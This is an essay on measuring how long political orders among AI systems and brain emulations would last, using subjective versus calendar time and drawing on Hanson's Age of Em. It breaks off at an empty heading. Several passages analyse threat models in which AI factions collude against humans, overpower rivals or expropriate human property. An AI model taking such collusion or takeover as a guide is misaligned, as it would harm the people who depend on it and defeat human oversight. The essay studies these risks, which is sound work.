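# Subjective time and calendar time in judging how long political orders among AIs would last

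## Two ways of measuring how long a political order lasts

A political order is a lasting arrangement of who holds power and by what rules. It can be the rule of a single emperor or a balance among rivals, such as the one between the United States and the Soviet Union from 1947 to 1991. Writers on artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether AI systems could form political orders among themselves, and how long those orders would last. The right unit of time for measuring this is not obvious, because a mind that runs on a computer may think many times faster than a person does.

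Suppose two groups of AI systems hold each other in check from the beginning of March until the end of May, when one overpowers the other. If both think a thousand times faster than people, each system does as much thinking in those three months as a human mind would in 250 years. The order was short-lived by the calendar, since a parliament could easily spend three months on one bill, but measured by its members' thinking it lasted longer than the constitution of the United States has so far.

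### Converting one measure into the other

Calendar time is time as clocks and calendars measure it, the same for everyone. Subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind gets through, expressed as the time a human would need for it. The speed-up, *s*, is how many times faster than a human a mind thinks. One multiplication connects the three:

subjective time = *s* × calendar time

| Speed-up (*s*) | Subjective time in one calendar month |
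|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months |
| 100 | about 8 years |
| 1,000 | about 83 years |

The speeds of 10 and 100 come from *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), in which Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The figure of 1,000 comes from *The Age of Em* (2016), in which the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of brain emulations, or ems, which are computer models of particular human brains that think and act as those people would. His typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed, so an era that takes a year or two of calendar time (he says "objective" time) lasts millennia for its inhabitants.

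Jacob Cannell's 2011 essay *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* gives a higher figure. It reasons that a brain-like design on electronic circuits might need a thousand clock cycles or fewer per thought, at billions of cycles per second. That would be a speed-up of about a million, or a subjective year every thirty seconds. The figure is calculated from hardware speeds and has not been tested on a working mind, and nothing below depends on it.

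Dividing subjective time by the speed-up *s* gives calendar time. The balance between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted 44 years. AI systems would do that much thinking in 4.4 calendar years at a speed-up of 10, in a little over five months at 100, and in sixteen days at 1,000.

The formula assumes a steady speed. If a group runs at *s* = 10 for one month and at *s* = 1,000 for the next, the two stretches add up to 1,010 subjective months, about 84 years, nearly all of it from the fast month. Members of the same order may also run at different speeds. Hanson thinks ems could run anywhere from a million times slower to a million times faster than a human, at a cost proportional to speed, with bosses running faster than most of their workers. Over the three months of the example, what he calls a kilo-em (*s* = 1,000) would get through 250 years of thinking, and a milli-em (*s* =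 1/1,000) a little over two hours. An order that includes both has no single age in subjective time. For political purposes, the subjective time that matters is probably that of whoever makes the decisions.

*s* describes the pace of one mind. A group that runs a million copies in parallel does far more work in a day, but no single copy gets more time to think.

### Why the question does not depend on machine consciousness

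"Subjective time" sounds like a claim about what it is like to be an AI, and some philosophers do use the same arithmetic to make such claims. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) treat duration as one of the ways there can be more or less conscious experience, and define it as "wall-clock time × speed of computation". On their view, a computer that runs the same computation in half the time produces the same quantity and quality of experience.

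That view is open to dispute. Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, separates how long an experience lasts by the clock, how long its subject judges it to last, and how long it feels. He finds no settled account of what the feeling of duration is, and argues that on the most plausible accounts a pain is not worse just because it feels longer. He also points out that time would presumably seem to pass at a normal pace to a brain emulation on fast hardware, as it does to us.

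We can discuss the politics of AIs without settling whether they feel anything. A chess program usually plays better after searching for an hour than after searching for a second, whether or not it feels anything. Similarly, whether a group of AIs has had time to negotiate a treaty, look for its loopholes and prepare to break it depends on how much thinking the group has done. Hanson likewise notes that most people who discuss ems ask whether they would be conscious, whereas he asks what sort of society they would live in.

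One of Mogensen's objections does carry over, though, and it is the one to worry about. He doubts that there is a natural unit for the amount of thinking a mind does. This hardly matters among humans, because their minds are so alike. But the more two minds differ, the more comparing their amounts of thinking is like asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

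An em's speed-up has a clear meaning because the em runs the same process as a human brain, only faster. An AI system that wasn't copied from a brain has no such baseline. We can only compare how long the system and a person take to do the same work, and the ratio will vary with the work. Suppose a system reads contracts a thousand times faster than a lawyer but is only five times faster at working out whether a rival is bluffing. Three months would then be equivalent to 250 years of reading contracts but only fifteen months of judging rivals. "250 subjective years" is therefore a fairly exact figure for ems but a rough one for other AIs. For those AIs, the relevant speed-up is the one for the kind of thinking that makes up most of their politics.

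The formula also counts thinking time when there is nothing new to think about. Amodei qualifies his estimate by noting that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit fast AIs. A system at *s* = 1,000 that waits a calendar week for a delivery waits nineteen subjective years.

### How old the order is, and how long outsiders have

An AI faction is a group of AI systems that acts together for shared aims against other such groups. A multipolar order is a political order in which several powers coexist and none can dominate the rest. Scholars of international relations usually call an order of two powers bipolar instead. In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein apply these ideas to AI and distinguish only between one surviving superintelligence and more than one. The two factions of the example therefore form a multipolar order in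 their sense.

How long a balance among AI factions lasts can be measured in its members' subjective time or in calendar time. Subjective time bears on whether the factions have had time to build up precedents, learn each other's habits and test each other's promises. Calendar time matters for people outside the factions, because that is the time in which they act. Their reaction window is the calendar time they have to notice a change among the factions and act before the next change.

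The two measures are easy to confuse. A forecaster who expects an order to last for centuries may mean subjective centuries, and a minister who hears the forecast may conclude that there is no hurry. An order that lasts 250 subjective years lasts 25 calendar years at a speed-up of 10, two and a half years at 100, and three months at 1,000. In 25 years a government can found an agency, staff it and learn from its mistakes, but three months may not be enough time to appoint the agency's director.

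The difference between the two measures matters most to anyone who hopes to stay safe by setting rival AIs against each other. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a reason to want rivals. If each new superintelligence has a ten per cent chance of sharing humanity's values, a single one in control gives humanity a ten per cent chance of a friendly ruler. If many coexist, about a tenth will be on humanity's side, and people may also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein grant that a long war among AIs could kill people as bystanders, but they tentatively judge several powers to be safer than one.

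I think the coalition part of this argument depends on the calendar in a way that the part about friendly AIs does not.

Friendly AIs could protect people at AI speed, but to join a coalition, people must find out which factions exist, choose one, agree on terms and deliver their side of the bargain.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model of how several powers come to survive shows where the two measures come apart. It has three main quantities: the time the leading AI needs to plan and carry out a decisive attack, the time the runner-up needs to prepare a defence, and the lag between the two AIs. The leader ends up alone if

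attack time < lag + defence time

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare, the runner-up lags by 15 days, and its defence takes 3 days. The runner-up is ready on day 18, before the attack comes, so both AIs survive. If everything happens a thousand times faster, both sides of the inequality shrink by the same factor and both AIs still survive. But the attack now takes 43 minutes to prepare, and any outsider who wants to help the runner-up has less than half an hour.

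The result changes if only some of the quantities speed up. Attack and defence may consist mostly of thinking, while the lag may depend on how soon human engineers finish building the second AI. With a lag of 15 calendar days and an attack time of 43 minutes, the leader wins easily. So it isn't safe to measure all three quantities in the AIs' subjective time, or all three in calendar time, without checking what each one consists of.

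Opponents of playing AIs off against each other tend to doubt that the rivalry would last. *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the plan to a city of sociopaths nominally ruled by a few children, who benefit as long as the sociopaths' factions fight each other. It argues that such an arrangement "couldn't stay stable for long". The children need to know how long that is in calendar time. If the factions would take thirty years of thinking to see that they could do better by joining forces, and they think 1,000 times faster than the children, the children have about eleven days.

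Thane Ruthenis's 2023 essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* explains how the children might lose even if the factions go on hating each other. His example is a pre-industrial tribe that tries to play two colonial powers against each other. The tribe makes one power a sensible offer. Before the tribe's next meeting, the two powers meet each other many times. The offer leaks, they use it in bargaining with each other, and the other power makes a better one. The tribe loses because the powers talk to each other much more often than to the tribe, even if they have no loyalty to each other.

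Ruthenis's argument is about how often the parties can negotiate, and a speed-up is one way to produce the imbalance he describes. If human negotiators meet each faction once a week, factions at *s* = 1,000 have nineteen subjective years to deal with each other between human offers. If the meetings were every hour, day and night, the factions would still have six subjective weeks between offers.

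## Hanson's era of brain emulations: a year or two outside, thousands of years inside

In *The Age of Em* (revised 2018), Hanson estimates the calendar length and the subjective length of the era of brain emulations with different arguments, so one estimate could be wrong even if the other is right.

### What an em is

To make an em, engineers would scan one person's brain finely enough to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals in the same way. In *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, Hanson told his interviewer, Fitch, that this is like moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can rewrite the program, which requires understanding it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so that the program simply runs. Likewise, engineers would not need to know how the brain thinks, but they would need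 good models of every type of brain cell, a detailed enough scan and a fast enough computer.

The em would also have the person's memories, so Hanson expects that an em switched on the day after the scan would need convincing that it was the emulation. He assumes that people can copy ems, erase them, and run them faster or slower, but can change them in few other ways.

Once an em has learned a job, every copy made of it knows the job too, so the workforce can grow as fast as factories build computers to run it. Wages fall to little more than the cost of the hardware. Humans cannot live on such wages, so they retire, mostly on income from investments in the em economy. Because employers want the best workers, most ems are copies of about a thousand people. Hanson calls all the copies of one person a clan.

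### Why the typical speed would be near 1,000

In the blog post *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson explains that an em's cost should rise only in proportion to its speed, because a brain works through a vast number of cells in parallel, each far slower than an electronic circuit. An em who thinks twice as fast costs twice as much but does twice as much thinking, so price alone gives no reason to prefer one speed over another.

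Career length sets a lower limit on how fast ems run. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says ems can work usefully for perhaps a subjective century before their minds become too inflexible to compete. Ems who train for a job want it to exist until they retire, but jobs change as the economy grows. If the economy doubles every month, an em must run at about *s* = 1,200 to fit a hundred-year career into one doubling.

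Distance limits the speed at which ems can meet in virtual reality, because a meeting feels natural only if signals arrive faster than the participants can react. Hanson puts the maximum distance for kilo-ems at 15 km. This fits a human reaction time of about a tenth of a second, since a kilo-em would then react in a tenth of a millisecond, long enough for light to travel 15 km and back. The maximum distance is inversely proportional to speed, falling to 1.5 km at *s* = 10,000 and 15 metres at a million. Kilo-ems can therefore meet anyone in a fair-sized city without moving, but much faster ems cannot.

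Both figures are approximate. *Variations*, a late chapter of the book, puts the typical em speed within a factor of four of 1,000 times human speed, or between 250 and 4,000 times. The first ems would run near human speed. After the jump to a faster standard, speeds might slowly fall as cities grew and signals took longer to cross them.

### How long the era lasts by the calendar

Hanson measures the past in economic doublings. He finds that the doubling time, the calendar time an economy takes to double in size, stayed fairly steady within each of three long eras and then fell abruptly. The era lengths in the table below come from his blog post *A Post-Em-Era Hint*.

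| Era | Length | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 2 million years | about 250,000 years |
| Farming | 7,000 to 10,000 years | about 1,000 years |
| Industry | 160 to 240 years so far | about 15 years |

The estimate then takes three steps.

1. Count the doublings in each era. Hanson gets seven to ten. Dividing length by doubling time gives eight for foraging and seven to ten for farming. Industry fits less well, because fifteen-year doublings over 160 to 240 years would come to between eleven and sixteen.
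2. Estimate the next doubling time. Growth became about 250 times faster when farming replaced foraging, and about 67 times faster when industry replaced farming. If the fifteen-year doubling shortens by a factor in that range, the next economy doubles every three to twelve weeks. A month is a convenient round figure.
3. Multiply. Ten monthly doublings take ten months and make the economy about a thousand times larger. Seven doublings of three weeks would take five months, and ten of twelve weeks a little over two years.

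"A year or two" falls well within that range. Hanson's later statements are less precise. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes one in which the economy doubles "every few months or faster" after a transition of roughly a decade. On those figures, the transition takes more calendar time than the era itself.

In *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015), Hanson argues that an em economy would grow fast because factories could make workers as quickly as machines. Today we can build machines quickly but cannot produce skilled workers quickly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before, and growth has to wait for better technology. In an em economy, that bottleneck would disappear until raw materials and land ran short. He concludes that such an economy might double in a month, a week or even less. As a check, he looks at how long factories now take to produce their own mass, which is a few weeks.

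### Whether faster minds would end the era sooner

So far the calendar estimate has not used the speed at which ems think. Hanson calls it a myth that fast minds mean much faster economic growth. Part of the explanation is that an employer could run a thousand ems at human speed for the price of one em at a thousand times human speed (a kilo-em) and get the same amount of thinking, and factories must first build the hardware in either case.

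Some readers of the book objected that fast minds would cut the era short by inventing its successor. By their arithmetic, a million excellent researchers, each running at a million times human speed, would do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. They would be working on ordinary AI, which programmers write or train instead of copying from brains. The em era would then end within hours, and its calendar length would have depended on the ems' subjective time.

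Hanson had several answers. A million ems at that speed cost as much as a trillion at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for them. Other fields could pay for the same speedup, except where physical processes slow them down. Research also has diminishing returns. Where economists have measured it, progress has grown roughly with the square root of the number of researchers.

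The reply to the objectors depends mostly on cost. They imagine a research workforce a hundred billion times stronger than today's. Even if the pace of research grows only with the square root of that strength, it would be about 316,000 times faster, and three centuries of research would take a little over eight hours. The em era can last longer than that because nobody can afford such a workforce until the economy has doubled many times, and each doubling takes weeks of factory work.

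Growth does affect speed, because ems pick a speed that fits a career into one doubling of the economy. A slower economy would let them run more slowly. If the economy doubled once a year, *s* = 100 would give them a subjective century per doubling. Ten doublings would then take ten calendar years but still about a thousand subjective ones. The subjective length of the era depends mainly on how long a human-like mind stays useful, so Hanson's estimate of it would hold even if his estimate of the calendar length were far off.

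### What a doubling is like from inside

At *s* = 1,000, a monthly doubling takes about 83 subjective years, so the em economy grows by about 0.8 per cent per subjective year, compared with nearly 5 per cent a year for an economy that doubles every fifteen years. Growth would seem slow to most ems, even though it would be the fastest in history. Hanson concludes that ems would find their world more stable than we find ours.

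If the em economy doubles every month, Hanson's conclusion holds over the whole range of typical speeds. Even at *s* = 250, a doubling takes 21 subjective years, longer than the fifteen years our economy takes. If the em economy doubles every week, the conclusion fails at *s* = 250, because a doubling then takes less than five subjective years.

It also fails for slow ems, whatever the typical speed. If the economy doubles every month, growth seems faster to any em with *s* below 180 than it does to us. An em retired to human speed would see the economy grow a thousandfold in ten months, and a milli-em, running at a thousandth of human speed, would see it double every 44 subjective minutes.

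At *s* = 1,000, a year or two of calendar time is only one or two thousand subjective years. The "several millennia" in the book's summary require speeds nearer the top of Hanson's range. At *s* = 4,000, a year or two is four to eight thousand subjective years.

A third way to measure how long a political order lasts is to count economic doublings. The balance between the United States and the Soviet Union lasted about three doublings of an economy that doubled every fifteen years. Three doublings of the em economy would take three calendar months, or about 250 subjective years for kilo-ems. Kilo-ems would match the Cold War's length in thinking time within sixteen days. Counting doublings is the better measure when a balance ends because one side outgrows the other, while thinking time is better when it ends because somebody thinks of a way around it.

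Suppose two em cities start at the same size, and one outgrows the other by doubling every 30 days instead of every 33. After 300 days the faster-growing city is nearly twice as large. Faster thinking does not make this happen sooner, because the gap depends on how fast the factories work. Kilo-ems in the smaller city would have about 820 subjective years to anticipate being outgrown, look for allies and change their policies.

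Hanson has noticed that each era has a cycle lasting about a third of its doubling time. He lists ice ages for foragers, the rise and fall of empires for farmers and the business cycle for industry, and *A Post-Em-Era Hint* suggests a period of about a week for ems. A week is nineteen subjective years for a kilo-em. If the em cycle resembled the farmers', empires would rise and fall about every week. But the three past cycles have little in common besides their length relative to the doubling time, and only one of them is political, so the pattern is poor evidence about how often em governments would fall.

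### Fast rulers, speed classes and clans

Hanson's ems differ in speed as people differ in wealth, and this shapes much of their politics. *Fast Em Bosses* argues that the more important a negotiation is, the more each side gains by out-thinking the other, so leaders pay to run faster. A single very fast em might fill the top thousand or more management posts of a large firm. Subordinates would briefly run at the boss's speed to report in meetings, and would have to let the boss inspect their feelings while the boss's stayed hidden.

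The same advantages make strong central rulers more feasible among ems than among humans. A ruler can fill the posts that need the most trust with spurs, which are copies made for a single short task. A ruler can also reassure doubters without revealing secrets. The ruler and a sceptical citizen each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computation that Hanson calls a safe. The ruler's copy shows the evidence to the citizen's copy, and the safe outputs only a yes or a no.

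Ems who often talk to each other want to run at the same speed, so speeds cluster at a few standard values, each about eight times the last. Above the kilo-ems there might be a class at 8,000 times human speed and another at 64,000. Faster ems are richer and win more arguments, so Hanson expects speed to mark status. He also expects the cultures of different speeds to drift apart.

A ruling council that thinks much faster than its subjects has to keep its hardware close together to hold natural meetings. Ems running at 8,000 times human speed would experience about 6,700 subjective years during ten monthly doublings, but could meet naturally only within about 2 km. At 64,000 times human speed, the limit is about 230 metres.

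One person, one vote breaks down when voters can copy themselves at will. *Ideas wanted*, a call for suggestions from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what could replace it. Hanson suggests weighting votes by speed. Since the cost of running an em is proportional to its speed, a clan that replaced one em running at a thousand times human speed with a thousand human-speed copies would pay the same and have the same number of votes. Hanson concedes that checking every voter's speed would require intrusive monitoring.

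Clans would be the natural parties in such a system. Members trust their own clan more than we trust our families, and clans already handle finance, legal liability and wage bargaining. Hanson thinks shifting coalitions of clans may dominate the politics of firms and cities, and that ems would look for ways to curb the lobbying and constant policy changes because of their expense. This is the closest the book comes to a multipolar order among AI factions, though Hanson's clans quarrel inside shared institutions and mostly inside one city.

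Messages between cities would travel much faster than goods or soldiers. A signal takes about seven milliseconds to travel 1,000 km and back, which is seven subjective seconds for a kilo-em. That delay would disrupt a conversation but hardly slow an exchange of written offers. A lorry travelling at 50 km/h would need eighteen minutes, or twelve and a half subjective days, to cross a city 15 km wide, and more than two subjective years to cover 1,000 km. Em diplomats could negotiate, fall out and reconcile many times while a single convoy was on the road.

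Hanson expects poverty to make ems more warlike and their greater age to make them less so. He also expects big cities to lead to fewer small wars and more big ones. He does not estimate how often wars would occur.

### How much weight the forecast can bear

Hanson acknowledges that the evidence for the calendar estimate is limited. He describes the inferences in *A Post-Em-Era Hint* as crude speculation from "only three data points". The estimate of the next doubling time rests on even less, since three eras give only two jumps in growth. He also warns in the book that such trends cannot go on for ever.

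More recent estimates, which assume full automation by AI and robots, give slower growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what each industry buys from the others to estimate how fast an automated economy could expand with present methods of production. It estimates a doubling time of about a year, or about two years if the economy consumes a moderate share of its output, and lists a 2001 estimate by Hanson among those that agree. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that automated factories could copy themselves about once a year, and predicts copying in days or weeks only with nanotechnology (machines that build things at a very small scale). At a year or two per doubling, ten doublings would take ten to twenty calendar years, which is a long time for a parliament and about ten times the "year or two" in Hanson's scenario.

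A more important difficulty for political orders is that the book describes a settled era. Hanson told Fitch that he set out to describe the era once it had settled down because a settled state is easier to analyse than a transition, and *Variations* adds that the book mostly treats the era as stable and unchanging. The year or two therefore measures how long an economic system lasts before another replaces it, and there might be one balance of power in that time or fifty. Hanson does warn that a big revolution could kill retired ems and ruin the humans who live off em investments, but the doublings do not indicate when one would come.

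The forecast also depends on ems arriving before other AI gets far. Hanson assumed that ordinary AI would be less than halfway to human ability when the first ems appeared. He reasoned that, at past rates of progress, it would take two to four more centuries to reach human ability, or about twenty doublings of the economy. If ems came at the halfway point, the em era would last the remaining ten doublings.

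### After language models

Contrary to Hanson's scenario, digital intelligence has come from machine learning rather than from measuring brains, as Belkin observes in *Lena, or the road not taken*. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* covers five species, from a worm with 300 neurons to humans with 86 billion.

Hanson grew more confident after the book came out. In the book, he expected his analysis to have "usefully informed" at least 30 per cent of futures that met his assumptions, and at least 5 per cent of all futures. In the later post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised the second figure to 80 per cent. He argued that software beats human brains largely because it runs on better hardware, and that ems would run on the same hardware. They would win back many of the jobs that humans had lost, and his analysis would stay relevant even if ems earned only a tenth of the world's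 income. The claim applies only once ems become as cheap as human workers, so the arrival of language models does not refute it. But in the post he also thought one team was so unlikely to invent general AI suddenly that only a small minority should plan for it, and he expected ordinary software to improve gradually.

Whether an em era is still possible depends on whether copied human minds would have any work to do alongside AI systems built to do it. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?* (2026) concludes that emulations will probably never compete with such systems at cognitive work. It argues that most of the value of investing in emulation now comes from a narrow and unlikely scenario in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. If this is right, the society described in *The Age of Em* will probably never exist.

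Parts of the reasoning also apply to AI systems not copied from brains. Any worker that factories can produce as fast as machines removes the bottleneck in *Brain Emulation Economies*, and any voter who can be in a thousand places at once upsets an election. The 1,000-fold speedup does not transfer well, because it depends on minds that take decades to train, go stale after a century and want their skills to last until retirement. A company can replace an AI model at any time, so the model has no career that must fit within one doubling of the economy. Without that link, its speed depends on hardware, design and what customers will pay, and its world may not look slow to it.

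## What fast politics would mean for people who live at human speed

The retired humans in Hanson's scenario keep their income from shares, land, bonds or patents only as long as em courts, banks and governments honour their claims. Ems who have retired to a slower, cheaper speed are in much the same position. Both groups depend on the politics of a society whose members may think a thousand times faster than they do.

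In his chapter on ordinary humans, Hanson expects human life to change only modestly during the em era, because a typical em lives through years in the time humans live through days. Most changes would come from outside, through wars, new products, and shifts in wages, interest rates and land rents. He calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will become the retirees of the em world, but warns that their property may be safe only while em civilisation stays stable. A typical em may live through a subjective millennium in one human year, and Hanson finds it hard to offer much assurance of stability over tens of thousands of subjective years.

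At *s* = 1,000, tens of thousands of subjective years pass in a few calendar decades, about as long as a pension has to last. A forty-year-old who hopes to reach ninety needs secure property for fifty calendar years, and the em era would cover only a year or two of them. Hanson told MIT IDE that he does not know what would follow, though humans and em retirees "will care greatly" about it.

### Caplan's objection

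The economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, supposed in a 2016 review for Econlib that each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humanity. Since ems live through millennia in one human year, he put the chance at around 40 per cent per human year.

Caplan does not say how many generations he fits into a calendar year, but his answer implies about a hundred, since 1 − 0.995^100 is 0.39. If a generation lasts 25 subjective years, that requires a speed-up of 2,500, which is within Hanson's range for typical ems. At *s* = 1,000, a calendar year would hold only forty generations, and the risk would be 18 per cent.

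Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that offering a reasonable hope is different from telling people not to worry. He added that he could say little about what would follow the em era, even if humans survived it. He did not dispute Caplan's arithmetic. Caplan then asked on Econlib where his argument went wrong, since it implied that ems would probably wipe out humanity one year into the era. That is slightly too early, because on Caplan's figures the chance of expropriation passes one half after 138 generations, or about 1.4 calendar years. This is still within the year or two that Hanson expected the era to last.

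Caplan was testing Hanson's premises, and his own forecast is different. In a shorter Econlib post he limits the objection to ems with a human psychology. Such ems would vastly outnumber humans, who would own most of the wealth and contribute nothing. He thinks the risk would rise over time, because within a few of their own generations the ems would have a separate identity and friends. But he expects employers to copy docile, robot-like people, whose ems would pose no serious threat. He also considers the arrival of ems astronomically unlikely.

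### Counting upheavals

The same worry applies to digital minds of other kinds, and to wars and revolutions as well as expropriation. If these events continue at "historically typical intervals" as digital minds experience time, a person would have to survive an implausible number of them in a normal lifetime. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires an "ultra-stable peace", together with social and economic protections.

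We can put both arguments into one formula. Suppose upheavals strike at random, one every *H* subjective years on average, regardless of how long ago the last one was. Someone who lives for *T* calendar years beside a society with speed-up *s* sits through *sT* subjective years of its politics. Therefore

expected number of upheavals = *sT* / *H*

chance of escaping them all = exp(−*sT* / *H*)

where exp(−*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. The *s* in the formula is the speed-up of the minds that make the politics. How fast the retiree thinks makes no difference to the chance.

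With *H* = 100 as a round figure, if politics runs at human speed (*s* = 1), a person has a 61 per cent chance of fifty calendar years without an upheaval. At *s* = 10, the same fifty years contain five upheavals on average, and the chance of having none is 0.7 per cent. At *s* = 1,000, one calendar year contains ten on average, and the chance of having none is about one in 22,000.

By the same formula, for a retiree to have a 90 per cent chance of no upheaval, *H* must be at least *sT* / 0.105, since exp(−0.105) is 0.9.

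| Speed-up (*s*) | *H* for a 90% chance of one quiet calendar year | *H* for a 90% chance of fifty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 subjective years | 475 subjective years |
| 10 | 95 | 4,750 |
| 100 | 950 | 47,500 |
| 1,000 | 9,500 | 475,000 |

Fifty secure years beside kilo-ems require a society with one upheaval in about 475,000 subjective years. Our species is only about 300,000 years old.

All of this assumes that upheavals come at a given rate per subjective year. Some writers think the rate would follow calendar time more closely. If it followed calendar time exactly, *s* would drop out of the formula and the retiree would face ordinary human odds.

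The formula also treats *H* as known, and the result is very sensitive to it. Suppose there is a nine-in-ten chance that *H* is 100, and a one-in-ten chance that fast minds settle their disputes so well that *H* is a million. Over fifty calendar years at *s* = 1,000, the retiree's chance of escaping upheaval is then about 9.5 per cent, nearly all of it from the second possibility. Moderate improvements in stability hardly help, because raising *H* from 100 to 1,000 still leaves fifty upheavals. The retiree's prospects therefore depend on whether some new kind of stability is possible, for instance through what Bostrom and Shulman call treaty bots, AIs that enforce agreements.

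Digital minds might also make *H* shorter than it has been in human history. Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who massacres a human population destroys the country's economic production. A conqueror who hacks or replaces a population of digital minds can leave the hardware intact and keep the production, which makes an attack more tempting.

### Whether the strong would protect the retired

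An upheaval need not ruin everyone. If retirees lose their property in each upheaval with probability *q*, their chance of keeping it for *T* calendar years is exp(−*qsT* / *H*). With *H* = 100 and *s* = 1,000, there would be about 500 upheavals in fifty calendar years, and a 90 per cent chance of keeping the property would require *q* to be about one in 4,700. Retirees could therefore be safe even in a turbulent society if nearly every faction that came to power left them alone.

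Hanson thinks factions might do so because the weak can shelter under the institutions that the strong use to keep peace among themselves. He once put this to about seventy retired people, and reports in *Retiring Humans* that many of them thought only empathy stops the rest of us from killing them and taking their property. He thinks economic reasons matter too, since robbing retirees would threaten the legal and financial system that everyone relies on. Ems do not expect to become human, but they do expect to retire, and retired ems are vulnerable in similar ways. He thinks this would protect humans only if ems rely on the same legal, financial and political systems as humans, or on closely connected ones, and keep many direct social ties with humans.

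In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi makes a similar argument about AI systems in general. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs, asks why the other 49 American states do not seize the roughly one trillion dollars of property in Alaska. They could change the law, and they would easily win a war. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next and would stop working and investing. He argues that AIs that owned property would have the same reason to leave human owners alone, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

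In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan (2026) objected that an American from another state can easily imagine being in an Alaskan's position, whereas a productive AI is not in the position of a human who produces nothing. The AIs could therefore agree to take property only from those who do no useful work. Assadi replied with an imaginary economy of weak, medium and strong AIs. The weak ones may still be useful when the humans lose their property, but one day they will be obsolete too, and they could then lose their savings under the rule they had helped to set up.

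This reply works only if AI progress continues or AIs want to retire, and Filan doubts that developers would want to build AIs that want to retire. He also suspects that AIs are easier to upgrade than people, because engineers can log an AI's training data and examine its artificial neurons. An AI that expects to be upgraded indefinitely has less reason to fear becoming obsolete.

The argument is stronger for ems, whose minds become inflexible with age. A kilo-em with twenty subjective years left to work will retire in about a week. If it then slows down to human speed, it will need the same extraordinary stability as humans, so working ems have a strong interest in keeping pensions safe. But they could protect retired ems and still rob humans, because they know they will never be human. Assadi answers that most ways of dividing the world, even natural ones, do not lead to war, and he sees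 no reason why conflict should set AIs against humans instead of one mixed coalition against another.

Assadi's historical cases are better evidence that expropriation is foolish than that it is rare. Between 1918 and 1921 the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and urban wages by about two thirds, though a civil war was also under way. Removing the Cherokees from their land in the 1830s, he says, made other tribes less willing to trust American offers and worsened later wars. Both governments went ahead anyway, less than a century apart. Retired humans beside a society at *s* = 1,000 would need such mistakes to be far rarer. The Bolshevik experiment lasted about three years, which would be about 26 calendar hours at that speed, so the owners could lose everything before most of them had heard of the policy.

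Assadi's most plausible case of profitable total expropriation is the British colonisation of Tasmania. Rising seas had isolated the island for about 12,000 years, its people had lost most of their technology, and they had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. He infers that humans are in more danger if they suddenly meet a separate and extremely powerful society of AIs than if AIs gradually join mixed organisations. Whether a change is gradual depends on whether it is measured in calendar or subjective time. Kilo-ems would build up 12,000 subjective years of history in twelve calendar years. Unlike the Tasmanians and Europeans, they and humans could talk throughout, but a kilo-em would wait nearly three subjective years for a human's next-day reply.

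The social ties in Hanson's second condition look weak for the same reason. In *The Ghosts Of Em*, he suggests that working ems would see slow ones as ghosts, set in their ways, slow to respond and of little use as allies. He thinks it is usually wise to ignore slow ems, since they sometimes hurt those who deal with them. The retirees' main protection would then be the shared legal and financial system, which em factions could in principle replace many times in a calendar year.

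### Retiring to a very slow speed

Retired ems could avoid much of the danger by continuing to run fast. An em's cost is proportional to its speed, so fifty subjective years cost about the same at *s* = 1,000 as at human speed. With *H* = 100, a retiree at *s* = 1,000 would live those years in eighteen calendar days and go through half an upheaval on average, while a retiree at human speed would take fifty calendar years and go through 500.

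A slow em gains time for its savings to grow. If savings double every month with the economy, they grow by about 0.8 per cent per subjective year for kilo-ems. If every upheaval wipes out the savings, waiting pays on average only when *H* is more than about 120 subjective years. Even then the average is misleading, because it comes from a few survivors who grow very rich. With *H* = 200, an em that slowed down for ten calendar months would have less than a 2 per cent chance of keeping its savings, though any that survived would be a thousand times larger.

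Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains that an em can cut its computing costs by running more slowly, but it needs the same memory to store its brain state at any speed. Once memory is the main cost, slowing down further saves almost nothing. From Grace's figures for the brain's memory and computing needs, Hanson estimated that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of one ten-billionth.

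"At these rates, immortality looks a lot like dying," Grace writes. At the middle estimate, an em that had been running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. Hanson's two-year em era would last six thousandths of a subjective second for such an em, and a thousand-year era about three seconds. Each second it experiences spans 317 calendar years, in which the formula gives more than 3,000 expected upheavals with *H* = 100 and *s* = 1,000.

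## Treaties and constitutions enforced by AI

Upheavals would have to come hundreds of thousands of subjective years apart for retired humans to live out their lives safely beside minds that think a thousand times faster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that a political order could last far longer than that. They argue that people could use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. A million calendar years is a billion subjective years for those faster minds, so such an order would last a very long time on either measure. The paper mainly addresses whether this is feasible, and says much less about how likely anyone is to do it.

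### What usually ends an order

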